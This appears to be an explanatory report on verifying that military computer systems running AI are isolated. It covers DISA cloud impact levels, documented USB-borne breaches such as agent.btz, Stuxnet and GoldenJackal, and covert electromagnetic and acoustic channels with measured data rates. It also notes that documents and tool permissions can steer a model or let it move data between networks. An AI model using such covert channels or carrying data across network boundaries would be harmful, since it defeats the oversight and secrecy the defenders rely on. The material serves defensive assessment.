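# Verifying that military computer systems running AI are isolated from outside networks

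## What does it mean to say that a military computer system is isolated?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive data on computer systems separated from the public internet. Officials and suppliers call these systems isolated or air-gapped, often as if the two words meant the same thing. Anyone who uses either word is making an isolation claim, which is a statement that a system has no uncontrolled path, in or out, to people or networks outside it. Commanders rely on such claims when they decide what to store on a machine and how much to trust what it displays.

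Since 2024 some of these systems have run commercial AI models, which brings new suppliers and very large files onto networks meant to keep outsiders away. On 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements with seven technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and added an eighth a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the eight as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some already had contracts and others were still settling terms, and the department gave no date for making the models available.

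### Air gaps and classified networks

An air gap is a separation between two systems that have no physical connection, so data crosses only when a person deliberately moves it, for example by copying a file to a USB drive and carrying it over by hand. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines an air-gapped computer as one that cannot connect to other devices by cable or wirelessly, so radio links count as connections too.

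People regularly carry files across the air gap to a military computer, which would soon be useless without software fixes, maps and fresh intelligence. The computer's security therefore depends on the people who decide what crosses. ABC-CLIO's *Air Gapping* recounts that Stuxnet, the virus that attacked centrifuges in Iran, came in on a USB drive.

A classified network is one that officials have approved for secret information, and it need not have an air gap. The main American example is SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, which links Defense Department organisations across many sites and also connects to the Secret networks of other federal agencies. NIPRNet is its unclassified counterpart. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the department's shared networks, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets the rules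 for commercial cloud services that join SIPRNet or NIPRNet.

Under those rules, SIPRNet traffic bound for a commercial data centre travels on government equipment inside government boundaries and over an ordinary telecommunications carrier's network the rest of the way. Encryption to a US national security standard stops the carrier from reading the traffic. DISA also lets users such as executives with travel kits reach SIPRNet from the public internet, but their encrypted traffic has to pass through approved gateways. So a route from the internet to SIPRNet exists by design, and outsiders are kept from using it by encryption, the configuration of the gateways and control over who holds the keys.

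None of this makes SIPRNet insecure. Good encryption may well be safer than an air gap that technicians cross with USB drives. But the two arrangements call for different evidence, and anyone who calls SIPRNet air-gapped is promising evidence of physical separation that nobody could produce. An inspector checks an air gap by looking for cables and radios and then studying how people move files. To check a classified network like SIPRNet, the inspector has to examine ciphers, key handling and gateway settings at every site, including sites that belong to other organizations.

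### Impact levels 5 and 6

Announcements about military AI often give an impact level instead of describing the network. DISA sorts cloud services into four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, according to how sensitive the data are and how much harm their loss would do. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data, and level 4 is for unclassified information that the law or government policy protects. Levels 5 and 6 differ as follows.

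| | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unclassified national security data, and other protected unclassified data that need extra care | Classified data up to Secret |
| Who may share the cloud | Defence and other federal bodies, with software separation between them | The same, on dedicated infrastructure in a facility with approval for classified work |
| How military users connect | Mostly from NIPRNet, through a monitored access point | Over private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits |
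| How an off-site supplier manages it | From a management network that has, or leads to, an internet connection | From a dedicated Secret management network |

Level 5 is not isolation in any ordinary sense, because DISA acknowledges that clouds at levels 4 and 5 which connect to NIPRNet are also connected to the internet. DISA asks the supplier for evidence that nobody can pass through the cloud from one network to the other, which is a narrower claim than isolation. Level 5 services must also keep working for NIPRNet users if the department cuts NIPRNet off from the internet. Unusually, an official can test this requirement directly, by cutting the connection and seeing what fails.

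At level 6, the cloud must be a "closed self-contained environment", including its processing, storage and management. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion guide for military customers, allows these clouds either to stand alone or to connect to Secret networks. The level alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether a cloud is air-gapped or connected to SIPRNet with a great many other machines. DISA also expects the Secret cloud to be an exact or close copy of the supplier's commercial product. The copy has its own hardware, but a flaw in the commercial software is likely to be in the Secret version too.

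The May 2026 agreements also cover "level 7", which Breaking Defense describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. DISA's guides only go up to Secret and refer anything higher to other policies, so an outsider who hears that a model runs at level 7 cannot use them to find out what separation that implies.

### Six claims inside one

The statement "the system is isolated" is too broad to test. It combines at least six claims, each with its own evidence and its own ways of failing.

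1. No network path joins the system to an outside network. Forgotten test cables and maintenance links count, and so do paths that exist only in software. DISA lists virtualisation software (which divides one physical machine among several users) and management systems among the things that can open a back door.
2. Nobody moves data in or out on removable media without control. An air gap depends on such media, so the evidence concerns who may carry a drive across, what checks it passes and whether the records are complete.
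3. The equipment gives off no signals that an outsider could use. Electronics radiate, and some of the radiation reveals the data in process; engineers call these signals compromising emanations. Whether they are usable depends on the distance to the nearest place where an eavesdropper could put a receiver.
4. Nobody tampered with the hardware before it arrived. Most of the evidence lies with manufacturers and shippers, often abroad.
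5. The software and data that people bring in contain nothing hostile. Every update reopens this question.
6. The supplier has no access after installation.

Under DISA's rules, the sixth claim is often false as worded. A supplier may manage a level 6 cloud from its own premises, over SIPRNet or an encrypted tunnel, if the management network is Secret and used only for that purpose. An accurate claim would be that only certain vetted employees have access, over a particular link that has no other users. To limit what those employees can see, DISA requires military customers to hold the encryption keys for stored data, unless an official accepts the risk of not doing so. Holding the keys protects data on a disk better than data in use, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt data before working on it.

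Verifying one claim does little to verify the others. For example, a bunker with no cables can contain a computer that someone altered at the factory. Uncertainty also accumulates across the claims. If an assessor is 95% confident of each of the six claims, and failures are independent, confidence in all six together is about 74% (0.95⁶). It could be as low as 70% or as high as 95%, depending on whether failures tend to occur separately or together. Assessors rarely have figures this precise, but for the same reason, six good inspection reports can still leave a weak overall case.

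### Secrets going out, tampering coming in

Isolation is meant to keep information from leaving a system (secrecy) and to prevent outsiders from altering its data or changing how it behaves (integrity). Integrity depends on what flows into the system. Many public statements about isolated systems mention only secrecy.

A computer can be protected against leaks and still be open to attack from outside. For example, analysts might study satellite photographs on a computer that receives them from a less secret network through a data diode, a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. If the diode works perfectly and the computer has no other connection, the analysts' conclusions cannot leak back through it. But every photograph is a file from outside, and image-viewing software has a long history of flaws that a malformed file can exploit. An attacker who got such a file into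 the stream could erase the analysts' work or quietly remove a vehicle from a picture, without needing a reply. If the diode were instead set up to send readings out from a power station's control system to head office, nobody could send the controls a command through it, but anyone who broke into head office could read the reports.

The two directions also interact. Hostile software that has come in can try to send data out, perhaps through a covert channel, which is a path that nobody meant for communication, such as variations in a machine's heat or sound. A weakness in integrity can therefore lead to a breach of secrecy, so an assessor concerned only with leaks still has to check what came in.

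### Why absence is hard to show

A single working connection proves that a system isn't isolated, but proving that it is isolated requires an assessor to rule out every possible path, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet. A search that finds nothing makes a hidden link less likely, by an amount that depends on how well the search can detect one. Suppose an inspector puts the chance of a hidden link at 10% and uses a method that would find such a link four times in five. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2% (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, divided by 0.02 + 0.9). If any hidden link would be a radio link and the inspector checked only cables, the chance stays at 10%. Repeating a search adds less evidence than the first search did, because a method that missed a link once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

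An assessor can reduce the number of possibilities to search by restricting what the system can do. For example, a machine doesn't need a radio policy if it has no radio hardware. Large general-purpose networks offer few opportunities for this kind of simplification. DISA says it cannot test its recommended settings against every software configuration because computing environments vary so much, and it gives no warranty that a system which follows all of them will be "100 percent secure".

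An assessor can offer assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a security claim holds against a stated attacker. The threat model describes what that attacker wants, where they can get to, and how much skill and money they have. Without a threat model, the claim has no definite meaning. A locked room with no network cable may defeat a criminal gang working from another continent but do little against an intelligence service that has recruited the cleaner or paid someone at the circuit-board factory. Two experts can disagree about whether the same room is isolated because they have different attackers in mind.

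Assurance also needs a date, because evidence gathered last year may no longer hold after technicians install updates, contractors add equipment or researchers publish new attacks. DISA's procedures allow for this. The agency can revoke a cloud service's approval, and it reviews any change in the supplier's ownership, for which it wants six months' notice. It was still reviewing the separation rules for level 5 when it published them in January 2025. The authorisation to operate, in which an official accepts the remaining risk of running a system, likewise rests on what assessors knew when the official signed it.

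A usable assurance statement is therefore much narrower than "the system is isolated". An example might be "On 3 March, a team with full access to the building found no transmitter in these twelve racks whose signal a receiver at the perimeter fence could pick up." This statement covers only part of one claim about isolation, and applies only to one kind of eavesdropper on the day of the inspection.

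### What an AI deployment consists of

An AI system on a military network has four parts that an assessor needs to distinguish. The first is the model weights, a file of learned numbers that determines how the model behaves. The second is the software that loads the weights onto specialised chips and uses them to answer requests. The third is the data the model reads, which consists of the user's question and, in many systems, documents that the software fetches to help answer it. The fourth is the set of tools that the operator lets the model use, which may include tools for searching a database, running programs or sending messages.

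An AI model can in principle run behind an air gap, because once its weights and software are on a local machine, it can answer questions without contacting the company that made it. The weights are still an import like any other, but an unusual one, because nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by inspecting its billions of numbers. Documents that the model reads can also influence what it does next, much as a user's instructions would.

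Different companies may supply the model and the servers. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the May 2026 group to CNBC as a mix of open-source and proprietary model makers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A claim that "the supplier has no access" may therefore need to be checked separately for the company that trained the model and the company that runs the servers.

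Tools affect the claim of network isolation most. A model that can only display text affects the world through the person who reads it. If the operator connects the same model to a mail system and a database on another network, the model can carry data between them. That route may not appear on any cabling plan, and the assessor will find it only by looking at the permissions.

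## How have isolated networks been breached?

In nearly every publicly documented breach of an isolated network, someone carried malware in on a removable drive, usually without knowing it. Although these cases are few and their records are incomplete, they are still the best evidence about which parts of an isolation claim fail in practice.

### agent.btz and Operation Buckshot Yankee, 2008

Until the autumn of 2008, American defence officials "did not think [their] classified networks could be penetrated", as William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said two years later (Garamone, 2010, in *Lynn*, a report for the Pentagon's own news service).

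In October 2008 an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, noticed a program on SIPRNet sending out signals to try to reach its makers. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) uses interviews with two dozen officials and other insiders to reconstruct what followed. The program was a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, and it had also reached JWICS, the network that carries top-secret information. The Finnish company F-Secure had named it agent.btz after it turned up on a NATO government's military computers that June.

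Agent.btz copied itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer, then onto the next computer that used the drive. Windows had a feature called autorun, which started programs on a drive as soon as a user plugged it in. The worm could therefore spread from the internet to a secret network with no connection between them if someone used the same drive on both sides.

Accounts of the first infection conflict. Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Officials told Nakashima that an American in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and later in a classified machine. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports an allegation that Russian intelligence planted the worm on drives bound for shops near NATO's headquarters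 in Kabul. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, also traces the outbreak to drives from a nearby stall.

Some of the troops who cleaned up the agent.btz worm doubted that spies had aimed it at the Pentagon. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, notes that it was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk class. Lynn told Shachtman that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not discuss the forensic evidence. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first infected drive.

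The disagreement matters because each account calls for a different safeguard. A rule that staff may use only officially purchased drives would have stopped a drive planted in a Kabul shop, but not a properly issued drive that someone had plugged into an infected café computer. Turning off autorun would have hampered the worm in either case.

It is also unclear how much harm the worm did. Lynn called it a "digital beachhead" from which data could move to foreign servers. Officials later told Nakashima that they had no evidence the worm ever reached a controlling server or delivered a secret document. Shachtman adds that SIPRNet and JWICS had minimal connections to the public internet, so an intruder might not have learned that the worm was inside. If that is right, the separation may have prevented the theft of secrets even though it did not stop the worm from getting in.

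The NSA's team worked out overnight how to answer the worm's signals with a shutdown command, and tested the method the next afternoon on a server at a DISA office. Cleaning the infected machines, an effort called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, said he asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month. Without that number, nobody could confirm that every machine was clean, let alone isolated.

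After the agent.btz breach, the Pentagon banned USB drives from November 2008 to February 2010 and sped up the installation of monitoring software on individual computers. The breach also strengthened the case for US Cyber Command, which began work in 2010. But Dawn reported in 2011 that new versions of agent.btz were still causing problems on American networks.

The ban also did not stop data from leaving. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* discusses the ban alongside the case of Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who gave classified databases to WikiLeaks. Manning copied them onto rewritable CDs, which still worked in the classified machines.

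### Stuxnet at Natanz, discovered in 2010

Iran ran the centrifuges at its Natanz uranium enrichment plant from control computers with no internet connection. Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, still reached those computers. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* describes how operatives got a USB device into a Windows machine, where the worm exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. Stuxnet then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

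According to The Cipher Brief, it is uncertain whether the person who carried the drive containing Stuxnet knew what was on it. In the same article's account, Stuxnet allegedly copied the information it collected onto other drives, so that the information could be sent back when one of them was connected to a computer with internet access.

VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while examining computers in Iran that kept restarting. By then the worm had spread to thousands of machines that had nothing to do with Natanz. Microsoft released a fix for the shortcut flaw that summer, but researchers showed in 2015 that it was incomplete.

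Agent.btz had made officials worry about stolen plans. Stuxnet did physical damage, and it didn't need to contact its makers because they had built its instructions into the worm before it entered the network.

### Drone computers at Creech, 2011

In September 2011 the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely fly Predator and Reaper drones. Wired magazine first reported it the following month. Many of the computers had no connection to the public internet, but crews used removable hard drives to load new maps and move mission video between machines. The military had restricted such drives after the agent.btz infection, but Creech was one of the exceptions.

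Wired reported that the malware recorded pilots' keystrokes, had infected both classified and unclassified machines, and kept returning after technicians removed it. The Air Force replied that the malware was a common nuisance that stole log-in details but could not send data out, and that it had infected a stand-alone support network separate from the flight controls. Both Wired and the Air Force blamed the portable drives. Wired credited the detection to monitoring software that the Pentagon had rushed to install after 2008, so one of the earlier remedies seems to have worked. Drone units then received orders to stop using the drives.

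The malware got into Creech through an exception to the Pentagon's general policy on removable media. The exception was on record somewhere, but an assessor who had read only the general policy would have judged Creech well protected.

### GoldenJackal, 2019 to 2024

The Slovak security company ESET reported in October 2024 that an espionage group called GoldenJackal had built two sets of tools to reach air-gapped government computers. The first set appeared at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August 2019. The group used the second against a national government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024.

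At the embassy, the attackers first had to infect an ordinary PC with an internet connection. Whenever someone plugged a USB drive into that PC, the malware hid a copy of itself on the drive. If someone then plugged the drive into an air-gapped computer, a user probably had to click on what looked like a folder before the malware installed itself. The malware then saved a description of the isolated machine to the drive. When someone next plugged the drive into the connected PC, the malware sent the description to the attackers, who could use the drive to send more programs back to the isolated machine.

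In the second campaign, the group divided the work among several machines. Some collected files, others stored them or passed on instructions, and others sent the results out through Google Drive or Outlook email. A defender who looked only for connections to suspicious servers could easily miss this traffic.

ESET never found out how GoldenJackal first gained access. It inferred from the malware's other parts that a component had copied files from the embassy's air-gapped computer to the drive, but it never saw that component. The company does not attribute the group to any state, and its report does not cover how the victims responded.

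### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, keeps classified information on a closed network and brings in outside data on portable drives when necessary. In February 2025 a soldier in Itami, near Osaka, reported that a computer was running slowly, and a scan found malware linked to a Chinese hacking group. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026), citing internal army documents obtained by the newspaper Nikkei, says the army had held the eight drives involved since disaster relief work in March 2024, and that six of them carried the malware. The drives had been connected to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements.

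Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force reported in September 2026 that personnel had brought in malware-infected USB drives themselves, outside the official purchasing system, and that nobody had scanned the drives before they were used on classified systems (三村, 2026, *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*). Investigators could not establish where the drives came from. Army rules required staff to scan outside drives on receipt and again during use. An auditor who checked the rulebook would have found this requirement, but only scan records or a surprise inspection of the drives in people's desks could have revealed that nobody was following it.

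In response to the news about the army, the Japanese government said in July 2026 that it was preparing a survey of USB use in local authorities across the country, TechNews' *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本啟動全國自治體大調查* (2026) reported.

North Korean hackers have also been building tools to breach isolated networks. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to APT37, a group backed by the North Korean state. One of its programs passes commands and stolen files back and forth on removable drives, much as GoldenJackal's did. Another spreads by hiding the files on a drive and putting malicious shortcuts with the same names in their place. Park does not name any isolated network that the group entered, so the campaign is better evidence of intent and ability than of a breach.

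Separation also appears to have held in some cases. According to The Cipher Brief, intruders who broke into Singapore's defence ministry in 2017 reached only unclassified systems, because more sensitive information was held on air-gapped networks. In November 2026 hackers got into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, warned that the breach could expose large amounts of tactical, personnel and logistics data. Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reported that it had not affected classified systems. That may well be true, but the report came out within days of the news, while the investigation was still under way, and the extent of a breach can be unclear at first. In 2008, for example, NSA analysts could not initially tell how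 long agent.btz had been on the secret networks.

### ESET's study of 17 malware frameworks

Individual cases may be unusual, so it helps to compare many attack tools. ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks (sets of programs that work together) that were publicly known at the time and built to attack air-gapped networks. The sample covered about 15 years and included agent.btz and Stuxnet, but not GoldenJackal's tools, which were not yet public.

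All 17 frameworks attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the air gap. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or autorun to start running or to spread. In most of the frameworks, which ESET called "connected", the attacker works remotely through an infected PC on the internet side, as GoldenJackal did. The rarer "offline" frameworks involve no internet-connected machine and appear to need an accomplice on site who prepares the drive, plugs it in and takes the stolen files away.

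About half the frameworks could send data out but could not receive commands. Once inside, they could only carry out preset tasks, such as copying certain kinds of document.

ESET found no framework that got data out through radio waves, sound, light or any other physical emission, although researchers such as Mordechai Guri at Ben-Gurion University have demonstrated many such methods in the laboratory. Some people claim to have seen these methods used in real attacks, but ESET knew of no such attack that anyone had publicly analysed and confirmed. The company therefore advises defenders to deal with USB drives first.

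SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* lists the main defenses, many of them inexpensive. They include disabling USB ports on isolated machines, cleaning any drive that must be connected, and preventing programs from running directly off a drive. ESET also recommends keeping isolated machines up to date, because many of the frameworks exploited flaws that the software's maker had already fixed. However, each update is another file that has to be carried in.

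ESET reports that every framework in the study was designed for espionage, but this finding partly reflects how the company chose its sample. It counted only malware that could pass information from the isolated system to the attacker, which excluded any tool that did damage without sending information back. Stuxnet, which is famous for sabotage, is in the sample, but it also collected information about industrial software projects on the machines it infected. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often attackers try to damage isolated systems or alter their data.

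### Crossing paths and direction of flow

| Case | Crossing path | What went in | What came out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent.btz, 2008 | USB drives used on both unclassified and classified machines | A self-copying worm | No evidence of stolen documents leaving | The worm's signals to an outside server |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | USB drive, carrier unknown | Malware that damaged centrifuges | Allegedly, information about the plant's network | Computers in Iran that kept restarting |
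| Manning, 2010 | CDs that an insider carried out | Nothing hostile | Classified databases | A tip to the authorities, and publication by WikiLeaks |
| Creech, 2011 | Removable hard drives for maps and video | Malware that stole log-in details | Nothing, according to the Air Force | Monitoring software |
| GoldenJackal, 2019–2024 | USB drives shared between connected and air-gapped PCs | Malware and further programs | Descriptions of machines and probably documents | Antivirus data from customers |
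| Japan's army, 2024–2025 | USB drives of unknown origin | Malware | Not established | A slow computer |

Hostile software got in during every case except Manning's. The evidence for data getting out is much weaker, and the one undisputed case involved a person with legitimate access. Guri, who has spent years looking for ways to get data out, told The Cipher Brief that doing so is the harder half of an attack. An air gap may therefore protect secrets from a remote attacker better than it protects the system from tampering. However, part of the difference in evidence could arise because malware stays on a disk for investigators to find, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

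### The breaches nobody has counted

Researchers can study only the breaches that someone discovered and then disclosed, and both steps can take years. According to SecurityWeek, a sample of the USBStealer framework dates from 2005, but nobody described the framework publicly until 2014. ESET reported the embassy attack in Belarus five years after it began. The Japanese infection lasted nearly a year before the soldier complained about the slow computer, and the public didn't hear of it for another 16 months. Some breaches taking place in 2026 will probably not become public until the 2030s, if at all.

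These cases came to light because the malware did something noticeable, so quieter ones may be missing from the record. Agent.btz sent out signals, Stuxnet spread too far, and the Japanese malware slowed a computer down. Antivirus companies find many new threats through reports that their products send back from customers' machines. ESET acknowledges that products on air-gapped computers send no such reports, which leaves what it calls a "significant blind spot". A connected framework has to infect a machine that the companies can monitor, but an offline operation with a careful accomplice and an inconspicuous program might leave nothing for them to notice.

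Leaks offer a small independent check on how many tools researchers miss. Three of ESET's 17 frameworks are known only from Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. The documents describe tools in operation between 2013 and 2016, but ESET had no sample of any of them. Three tools are too few to give a reliable detection rate. If researchers normally found 63% of such tools, they would miss all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Missing all three would be very unlikely if researchers found nearly everything a capable intelligence agency uses, but the leak is consistent with almost any lower detection rate.

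The same problem affects the finding about emissions. Investigators can collect a USB drive and examine its contents, but a radio signal is gone once it has been received. A leaked catalogue of NSA equipment, published in 2013, lists USB plugs with hidden radio transmitters for communicating with software on air-gapped computers. These plugs have their own radios, unlike malware that turns an ordinary computer into a transmitter, so ESET's study of malware frameworks would not have counted them. Even so, the leak revealed that at least one agency had equipped itself to cross air gaps by radio.

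Nobody can calculate a breach rate from these cases, because nobody outside government knows how many isolated networks exist or how closely anyone watches them. A single network's clean record may not mean much either. The Japanese network had a clean record until February 2025, but by then the malware had been on it for most of a year.

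## How much can leak through electromagnetic and other physical emissions?

An inspector who has accounted for every cable and USB drive on an isolated network still has to consider the signals the equipment gives off. The risk depends mostly on how fast an eavesdropper could extract data from those signals, and from how far away.

### Why circuits radiate

Computers represent data as changing voltages and currents, and a changing current produces electromagnetic waves. Any wire or circuit board track can act as an unintended antenna, but usually only at high frequencies. *Injected and Leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) puts the useful range at millions of cycles a second and above, while the electrical signal for speech in a headphone wire stays below 20,000 cycles a second. Eavesdroppers have therefore had most success with fast digital signals, such as those in screen cables and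 USB keyboards. Newer equipment tends to emit less because it runs at lower voltages and has better shielding.

A passive eavesdropper needs a receiver within range of the machine's compromising emanations, but no malware and no access to the machine, and sees only what happens to be on the screen. An attacker who uses a covert channel must first get malware onto the machine to vary its emissions, but can then choose what to steal, for example by searching the disk for an encryption key.

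### From teleprinters to HDMI cables

The US military learned about compromising emanations by accident. During the Second World War, a Bell researcher was testing an encryption device the company had sold to the armed forces. Each time the machine moved a step, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab, and the researcher found that the spikes revealed the unencrypted message. The NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal history that Crypto Museum dates to 1972, recounts that the Army's Signal Corps was sceptical and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) from a Signal Corps code centre, and recorded signals for an hour. Within three or four hours they had recovered about 75% of the text.

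Bell suggested shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking its signals with others. But the shielded version trapped heat and was hard to maintain, so the Signal Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. The edge of that zone was only 50 feet from the centre, so it apparently would not have stopped the Bell engineers.

The problem was then largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same kind of machine a quarter of a mile down its signal line. A new policy required signals intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their emissions masked each other, or get a waiver. The NSA history describes the 200-foot figure as "quite arbitrary"; it was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could maintain. According to the same history, some emissions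 could be picked up half a mile or more away through the air, and a mile or more away along power lines, telephone lines and water pipes. The agency gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST.

Public research began in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck published a paper on reading a cathode-ray screen from tens of metres away with $15 of equipment.

Modern digital screen cables are harder to eavesdrop on. An HDMI cable sends each 8-bit colour value as a 10-bit code, too fast for most receivers to follow bit by bit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *TrojPix* that a slower receiver can still pick up an average for each pixel, and that the averages differ between colours. The eavesdropper gets a distorted picture, which machine learning can help to restore. Antipov describes Deep-TEMPEST, a system from the University of the Republic in Uruguay that reconstructs screen images from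 an HDMI cable's emissions. It uses an ordinary antenna and an inexpensive software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its signal processing in software. The researchers published their code and data, so an attacker needs less expertise.

Older analogue cables are easier targets. *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (2026) reports an experiment on a display that imitated a Brazilian voting machine. The researchers used a household television antenna and a software-defined radio to recover an image of the ballot from another room, through a masonry wall.

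### What malware can send out

Recent covert channels vary widely in speed. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes one at the slow end, in which malware with administrator rights signals by controlling the computer's USB devices. The researchers tested it on a Windows laptop and an Ubuntu desktop. A phone charging from the computer received 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second, and an observer watching the light on a USB mouse could read 1 bit a second. The attack worked with none of the five peripherals they tried on the Ubuntu desktop. Radio reception succeeded in two short examples, but only with the antenna touching the cable. The researchers did not measure an overall error rate.

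SPECTER's faster version requires a clear view of the mouse, and its slower version requires someone to plug a phone into a classified computer. A site that lets people do that probably has more urgent security problems than SPECTER.

In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), an infected computer sent data to an infected smartwatch more than 6 metres away, at 5 to 50 bits a second, by playing sound at the upper edge of human hearing through a speaker. With a laptop's speakers, there were no errors at 5 bits a second at any distance up to 9 metres. At 50 bits a second, 12.5% of bits were wrong at 6 metres, and the message was lost completely at 8 metres but came through perfectly at 9, possibly because of echoes.

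Nearly all of these error rates are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that each test sent only about 24 bits. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate, since 24 bits without an error are consistent with a true error rate as high as 12%. Guri also estimates that the wearer's torso can weaken the sound more than a thousandfold when it is between the speaker and the watch.

The fastest channel is TrojPix, in which malware with ordinary user rights changes the pixels on a screen to alter the radio emissions from the video cable. None of 50 volunteers noticed the changes. Zhang and colleagues picked up the emissions with a directional antenna, an amplifier and a software-defined radio. The rate peaked at 8.1 million bits a second at 20 metres, but averaged about 2 million when they sent a 10-megabyte file over 10 metres. About 99% of raw bits were correct at 20 metres and 91%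 at 120 metres, and one complete packet got through at 208 metres outdoors. A concrete wall 30 centimetres thick made little difference.

Video cables have been a target for years. In 2014, a channel called AirHopper sent 480 bits a second over 7 metres. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) reached 21,600 bits a second and a range of up to 87.5 metres. TrojPix's peak rate is nearly 17,000 times AirHopper's, so a safety margin based on the 2014 results would have been far too small twelve years later.

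### Sending signals in

Radio waves can also carry commands into a machine that has no radio receiver. In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) tested 14 small embedded devices, including a drone and eight cryptocurrency hardware wallets. In all of them, circuit-board tracks picked up radio waves, which software on the device could detect through components that normally measure voltages.

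In the main experiment, a 20-watt transmitter sent 1,000 bits a second to an ordinary microcontroller board. There were no errors at 3 metres, and 781 of 12,565 bits (6.2%) were wrong at 20 metres. Results were similar through a concrete wall at 5 metres. At 100,000 bits a second, the researchers checked only that a simple repeating pattern was still visible.

This method still requires malware on the device to receive the signal. The team tested bare circuit boards, whereas a real device may have a case that blocks some of the signal, and they didn't test desktop computers or servers. The result still matters for integrity, because an attacker who gets malware onto a device once, through a USB drive or a tampered part, might be able to send it new instructions from outside the building.

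Yan and colleagues extracted information from household devices without malware by aiming a radio signal at them. Components such as amplifiers mixed this signal with the device's own electrical signals and radiated the combination. The researchers recovered intelligible headphone audio from up to 30 metres away, and most of the 11 products they tested leaked something at more than 2 metres. The general idea isn't new to governments, as the NSA has long had a separate name, TEAPOT, for emanations that an adversary deliberately provokes.

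### How much data a leak can carry

Claude Shannon's capacity formula gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data reliably, however clever the coding:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies in use, in hertz), and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the receiver. This version assumes that the noise is random and spread evenly across the band.

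A leak with a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal exactly as strong as the noise has a capacity of 1,000 bits a second (1,000 × log₂ 2). In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance, so doubling the receiver's distance cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to a quarter and capacity to about 320 bits a second. At ten times the distance, capacity is about 14 bits a second. Shielding also weakens the signal. Every 10 decibels (dB) of shielding cuts its power by a factor of ten, so a 40 dB shield at the original distance would leave about one bit every seven seconds.

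Added distance reduces capacity much less when the signal is strong. If the signal starts out 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, doubling the distance reduces capacity by only about a fifth.

Experimental data rates can be far below capacity. For example, when Guri sent 50 bits a second from a powered loudspeaker to the watch, the signal at 9 metres was about nine times as strong as the noise. If that ratio held across the 1,000 hertz between the two tones used, the formula would allow about 3,300 bits a second. Echoes and wrist movements would lower the real figure, but 50 bits a second is clearly a poor estimate of ultrasound's maximum rate. A cautious assessor would instead measure the strongest signal at the perimeter, assume the best receiver and largest antenna someone could hide there, and calculate the limit.

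At 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second to send, and a 20-kilobyte document takes 2 minutes 40 seconds. A one-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 trillion bits, so it would take about 250 years. The table compares this rate with the fastest rates from the three outbound experiments, ignoring errors and interruptions.

| Channel | Bits a second | 256-bit key | 20-kilobyte document | One-terabyte file |
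|---|---|---|---|---|
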